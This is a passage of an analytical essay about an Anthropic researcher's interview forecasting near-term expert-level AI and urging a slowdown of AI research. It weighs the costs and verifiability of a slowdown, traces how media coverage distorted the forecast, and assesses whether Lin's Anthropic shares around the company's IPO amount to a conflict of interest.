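Lin avoids much of this problem by asking all AI companies to slow down, not just Anthropic. If they all slowed by the same proportion, their order wouldn't change. Getting them all to do it is difficult, but they are more willing to talk about it than they used to be. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes the reply that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave to Amodei's first essay: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably too.

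Karpf doubts that the industry should set its own pace, because the company asking for restraint was also winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In the newsletter that accompanied the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay the stock-market debut. His objection is a reason not to rely on companies' promises, which strengthens the case for a compulsory slowdown and doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea.

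### What would people lose by waiting?

Slower research would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and delay matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

About 60 million people die every year. If broadly superhuman AI could immediately prevent one death in ten, delaying it by 3.9 years would result in about 23 million more deaths. But extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to reduce that chance by about 1.5 points.

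Someone as worried as Hubinger could easily believe that a few extra years would achieve this. It is less clear for Lin, because most of Lin's 20 percent seems to be outcomes in which people survive. Lin's case therefore depends partly on how bad it would be for people to live comfortably without control, which a count of deaths doesn't measure. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would lose the most from extinction or a permanent loss of control.

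These figures probably overstate the harm of delay. Doctors and scientists could go on using existing AI, and many treatments would still need years of clinical trials. AI would also keep improving, with each year bringing as much progress as three months do at today's pace.

### What is a quarter, and how could anyone check?

A company could cut its researchers, their computing power or its number of releases to a quarter, and each would slow progress by a different amount. Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli used to divide the credit for Anthropic's acceleration, gives a rough idea of the difference:

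| What the company cuts to a quarter | Software progress falls to |
|---|---|
| Researchers' work | 47 percent of its old pace |
| Computing power for experiments | 54 percent |
| Both | 25 percent |

A company that cut only its computing power would have to give up about 95 percent of it to slow research to a quarter of its pace. Cutting releases might not slow research at all, since the company could keep improving its models in private.

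Measuring progress itself would be even harder. METR couldn't estimate Anthropic's pace to within a factor of two, even from inside the company. An inspector with that much uncertainty might not notice if a company that had promised to slow to a quarter of its pace was running at half.

Rules about things that inspectors can count would work better. The AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could check compliance using records of what each chip was doing, though a company might disguise research as work for customers. Waiting periods are also fairly easy to check, because the only question is whether a model took part in research before the period ended. But someone has to decide which models are capable enough to be covered, and a company could try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements instead of one large one.

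A complete pause would be easier to verify than a slowdown to a quarter of the pace, because any large training run would break the rule. This is an advantage of the AI Futures Project's proposal over Lin's, especially in an agreement between countries that don't trust each other.

Embedded evaluators could check most of these rules inside companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. An evaluator who finds that a company has broken a voluntary promise can do little except tell people.

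Amodei partly answers this in his second essay. He now wants the government to have the power to stop companies from releasing a dangerous model, and from training it or using it internally. He also opposes letting companies escape liability for harm just because they followed the rules. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but expects disputes over individual models because the science of measuring their risks is still poor. Officials would have less to dispute under a fixed cap on computing power.

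## How was the interview reported, and does Lin's stake in Anthropic matter?

Lin's prediction about jobs got much more attention than the call for a slowdown. Most people who heard of the interview probably saw a headline or a short clip, and many headlines made the job losses sound much closer than Lin did. Some writers accused Lin of frightening people to raise the value of Anthropic's shares.

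### How the story spread

Palisade appears to have published the video on Sunday 15 November. Two days later, two X users posted clips from it, and Mark reproduces the start of both posts. One quoted Lin as saying that "pretty much all humans on earth" would become permanently unemployable and have to rely on government welfare. The other gave his forecast of 1.3 years.

The Serbian newspaper Telegraf ran a story on 18 November. On the morning of the 19th, three Indian sites published or updated theirs within an hour of each other: the Free Press Journal, IBTimes India (Gupta) and Sakshi Post (*AI Could Make Humans Unemployable by 2027?*, 2026). The Israeli site Walla, Futurism and several blogs covered the interview the same day. The Chinese site IT Home and a second Serbian site, Štreberi, followed on 21 November. IBTimes UK published the last story, *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher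 Warns* (2026), on 24 November.

Many of the writers who covered the interview relied on the clips or on each other. Mark's article consists mostly of the two posts and a few sentences about Anthropic's economic policies. *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment* (Polemic Paine, 2026) starts from the "tweeted version" of Lin's remarks. Werdmuller responds to Futurism's article rather than the video. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Says Humans Are Doomed, Days Before IPO Pays Him* (Clementine, 2026) makes the same accusation as Futurism and uses a picture with almost the same file name. In China, the financial site Eastmoney republished IT Home's text.

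The phrase "government welfare" may be another sign that some reports drew on the clips. Wilkins, in Futurism, quotes Lin talking about people "needing to rely on the state", while the post on X, Gupta, Sakshi Post, Mark, Polemic Paine and IBTimes UK all have "government welfare". This is weak evidence, because the phrase is common and Lin may have used it elsewhere in the hour.

At least four writers seem to have used the full interview. Wilkins and GOLIKEHELLMACHINE link to it, and the Free Press Journal and IT Home report Lin's remarks about robots, which the posts on X don't appear to mention. Polemic Paine also names the interviewer, Eli Tyre of Palisade.

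No large international news organisation seems to have covered the interview, though the BBC had shown interest in the subject in September, when it reported Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction. One reason may be that Lin isn't one of Anthropic's leaders. Another may be that Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, made a more alarming forecast a day after the video came out.

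### What the headlines changed

Lin gave a date for when AI will match the best experts, but not for when people will become unemployable. Several reports merged the two predictions.

| Wording | Where it appeared | What Lin said |
|---|---|---|
| "Unemployable by 2027?" | Sakshi Post | AI will be *able* to do the work by about the end of 2027 |
| "In a span of mere months" | Wilkins | People will first move to another occupation and become unemployable "sometime after that" |
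| "15 months" | Gupta | AI will match the best experts in about 1.3 years |
| "General superintelligence" | X | AI will be at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field |

Sakshi Post's headline is the most misleading, and its own article contradicts it twice. The article gives Lin's forecast as 15 months, which would end in 2028, and says the forecast "does not establish" that AI will completely replace the workforce in that time.

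Wilkins's "mere months" is just as wrong, and the article doesn't soften it with a question mark. Wilkins then quotes the words that contradict it, including "sometime after that". Wilkins also accuses Lin of scaremongering, but the article makes Lin's forecast sound much more frightening than it was.

Gupta's 15 months is Lin's 1.3 years rounded, but the headline continues "predicts end of human jobs", so a hurried reader could easily apply the 15 months to the end of jobs too. The summary of the IBTimes UK article similarly says that almost everyone could be living on welfare "as superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027", although the article begins by saying that this could *eventually* happen.

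The post about "general superintelligence" may be more accurate than it looks, even though Lin's forecast falls short of what researchers usually mean by "superintelligence". The poster later calls chess engines "narrow glimpses of superintelligence" because no human can beat them. If the word just means being better than every human at something, *general* superintelligence is close to what Lin described. But most readers wouldn't have known that the poster meant this.

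Some headlines also misquote Lin. The Free Press Journal has "All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable" in quotation marks, and Gupta has "All humans will become unemployable". In the fullest quotation available, Lin said it was "very likely" for "pretty much" all humans. Walla's headline keeps "almost all" but says people will become *unemployed*, a weaker claim because an unemployed person may find another job.

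The Free Press Journal published the best report, despite its headline. It explained that companies would first have to build billions of robots, that the date was Lin's personal forecast and not Anthropic's position, and that Lin wanted companies to slow down. Wilkins, Mark and Sakshi Post left out all three points. IT Home included only the point about robots, but also reported that Lin thought mass unemployment in 2027 was extremely unlikely.

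Polemic Paine also mentioned robots, then asked which of Lin's claims deserve the most trust. The navvies who dug Britain's railway cuttings in the 1830s knew more than anyone about moving earth. They could have predicted that coaching inns would lose customers, but probably not that Thomas Cook would run his first railway excursion in 1841 and go on to invent the package holiday. Similarly, Lin may be good at predicting what AI will be able to do and worse at predicting how society will respond. That seems right, although the holiday business needed human workers, and Lin is predicting machines that could do that work too.

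### Anthropic's share sale

In the same week, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on Thursday 19 November at $111.50, rose as high as $114.99 and fell to around $95 by mid-afternoon. They closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

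CBS News calls Anthropic's initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public) the largest in history. SpaceX initially raised $75 billion in June, but EconoTimes reports that its total reached $86.25 billion after the banks running the sale bought extra shares. Whether Anthropic holds the record therefore depends on whether such extra shares are counted.

The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). EconoTimes values the employees' shares at $232.5 billion, an average of about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 workers. Lin's holding isn't public, but it may be well below the average because Lin has been at Anthropic for only a year and a half and earlier employees probably hold much more.

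### The accusation against Lin

Wilkins asks who benefits from quotes like Lin's and answers, "Well, Lin, for starters." The accusation is roughly:

1. Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares, so Lin gets richer when the price rises.
2. Frightening claims about AI make Anthropic's product seem more powerful, so investors will pay more for the shares.
3. Lin's claims came out days before trading began.
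4. So Lin had a financial reason to exaggerate.

Wilkins supports the second premise by quoting the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote in April 2026 that "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch." Werdmuller similarly thinks that claiming AI will end civilisation is a great way to make it seem more powerful than it is.

Lin had something to gain. If the average holding is worth $43.9 million, a 1 percent rise adds about $440,000. Even if Lin's holding were a tenth of that, the same rise would add about $44,000.

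Wilkins makes two accusations that don't fit together well. The article opens by suggesting that Lin, to get rich, would unleash a technology that destroys "life as we know it". It then says that the best AI models are "laughably unproductive" at work. A technology that feeble isn't about to destroy anything, though Lin may be misleading investors about it. If AI is as dangerous as the opening suggests, Lin's warning is true and people ought to hear it.

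Lin, Palisade and Anthropic don't seem to have responded publicly. Wilkins quotes no comment from any of them and doesn't mention asking for one.

### Could the interview have raised the price?

The interview had little time to affect the offer price. The clips appeared on Tuesday, Anthropic set the price on Wednesday, and most of the articles came out on Thursday or later. Investors had already had weeks to study the company's finances, since it had filed its prospectus in late October, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #192*.

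The clips are more likely to have influenced members of the public than professional investors. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares, or about $16 billion worth, for individual investors. A few of them may have seen Lin's remarks and decided to buy. But it would take a great many such people to move the price noticeably, because $15 billion worth of shares changed hands in the first minute of trading.

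The first day's rise doesn't look like a result of fear either. Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent, slightly less than the 19 percent SpaceX's shares gained on their first day. Anthropic's gain is still fairly impressive, because the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3 percent that day. But investors had plenty of reasons to want the shares, and nobody can tell from one day's prices whether the interview was among them.

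Any effect would also have been tiny compared with ordinary price movements. Between the opening trade and the close, the average employee's holding lost about $7.6 million. Companies usually stop employees from selling for several months after a listing. If Anthropic did the same, Lin would care about the price in 2027, and by then most investors will have forgotten the interview.

Lin may not have chosen the timing, because Palisade published the video. Palisade may also have recorded the interview in September, which would explain the mismatch between 1.3 years and the end of 2027. In that case, Lin was speaking about two months before trading began, but might still have known that a share sale was coming.

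### Does fear attract investors?

Some of Lin's claims would probably make investors want Anthropic's shares, but others should put them off.

| If investors believed that... | Anthropic's shares would probably... |
|---|---|
| AI will match the best experts in 1.3 years | Rise a lot |
| Almost everyone will become unemployable | Rise or fall |
| There is a 20 percent chance that AI sidelines humanity | Fall |
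| AI companies will cut research to a quarter of its pace | Fall |

The first claim fits the accusation well. A company that could sell the work of the world's best lawyers, programmers and film directors would be worth far more than $1.5 trillion, unless competitors sold the same thing and drove the price down.

Permanent unemployment is less clearly good for shareholders. AI companies would have taken over work that employers now pay people to do. But angry voters might demand heavy taxes on those companies, and Anthropic's policy framework mentions taxing the use of AI if unemployment gets high enough. An investor who expected AI to take control of the world would have even less reason to pay $83 for a share, because the AI might not respect anyone's property.

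Anthropic emphasised hope when it was trying to sell shares. Inquisitr quotes Dario Amodei telling investors in a promotional video that AI could create "an age of miracles", though he added that the company must manage the risks carefully. Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. You would expect more fear in the video if fear were the ultimate sales pitch.

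Anthropic's filings did include frightening warnings, and another Futurism article said it appeared to be the first company to go public while warning that it might destroy humankind. These warnings don't show that Anthropic thinks frightening people is good for business, because American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and a company that leaves one out can be sued.

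Fear may motivate customers more than investors. A business that hears AI will soon outperform all its staff might buy Claude to keep up with competitors, which would help Anthropic's revenue and eventually its share price. But the business could just as easily buy from OpenAI or Google, and even if it chose Claude, Lin would receive only a tiny share of the benefit.

### Would someone promoting the shares ask for a slowdown?

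Lin's call to cut research to a quarter of its pace is hard to reconcile with the accusation. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about 23 times the $65 billion a year it was earning in September. Investors pay that much only if they expect earnings to grow a lot, and slower research would probably slow that growth. Wilkins's Futurism article doesn't mention the proposal.

A determined cynic could still attribute Lin's advice to self-interest. Lin might have been confident that no company would follow it, so that giving it risked nothing and made both Lin and Anthropic look responsible. A slowdown could even help Anthropic if every company joined in, because Anthropic would save money on research and might keep its lead. David Karpf made a similar point about Amodei, whose company was ahead when he asked for restraint.

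But if predicting powerful AI and asking companies to build it more slowly are both marketing, it is hard to think of anything an Anthropic employee could say about AI that wouldn't be. That makes the accusation almost impossible to disprove, and the simpler explanation is that Lin is worried.

Other employees' behaviour also suggests that the worry is real. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) reports that staff worried about the two companies' unreleased models were starting to suspect that their leaders cared too much about winning the race. If such warnings were a marketing strategy, the leaders should have welcomed them.

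This is weaker evidence about Amodei and other executives, who have more control over what their companies say and far more money at stake. An employee can be sincere even if their fears are useful to the company.

### Does a conflict of interest make the forecast less likely to be true?

Lin's shares affect how much weight we should give Lin's prediction of when AI will match the best experts, but they have almost no effect on when it will happen.

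Suppose an expert with no shares would have an 80 percent chance of making this forecast if it were correct and a 20 percent chance if it were wrong. The forecast would then favour the early date by four to one. If owning shares made the expert willing to exaggerate, the 20 percent chance might rise to 60 percent, and the forecast would favour the early date by only four to three. If the expert would say the same thing whatever the truth was, the forecast would be evidence neither for nor against the early date.

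Even someone who accepts everything Wilkins says about Lin's motives should ignore the forecast, not assume the opposite, and look at the other evidence. Some of that evidence has the same problem, since Anthropic's employees report their own productivity and Anthropic supplies much of the data. But METR took no money from Anthropic for its study, and the AI Futures Project, which isn't an AI company, gives a 35 to 65 percent chance of something very similar by the end of 2027.

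Owning shares doesn't seem to determine what people predict, either. Anthropic's staff generally receive shares, yet a large minority don't expect AI to be able to do 80 percent of their work by 2030. Ege Erdil, who works for Google DeepMind, expects full automation to take until about 2040, though DeepMind's owner also profits from excitement about AI.

Lin may also have taken the job, and so received the shares, because of these beliefs. In that case Lin would hold the same view without the shares, although working among colleagues who agree might have made Lin too confident.

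Reports of the interview should still have mentioned Lin's stake, because readers who don't know about it can't judge how much it matters. The Free Press Journal left out the shares, though it described Lin's call for a slowdown. Futurism described the shares but omitted that call.
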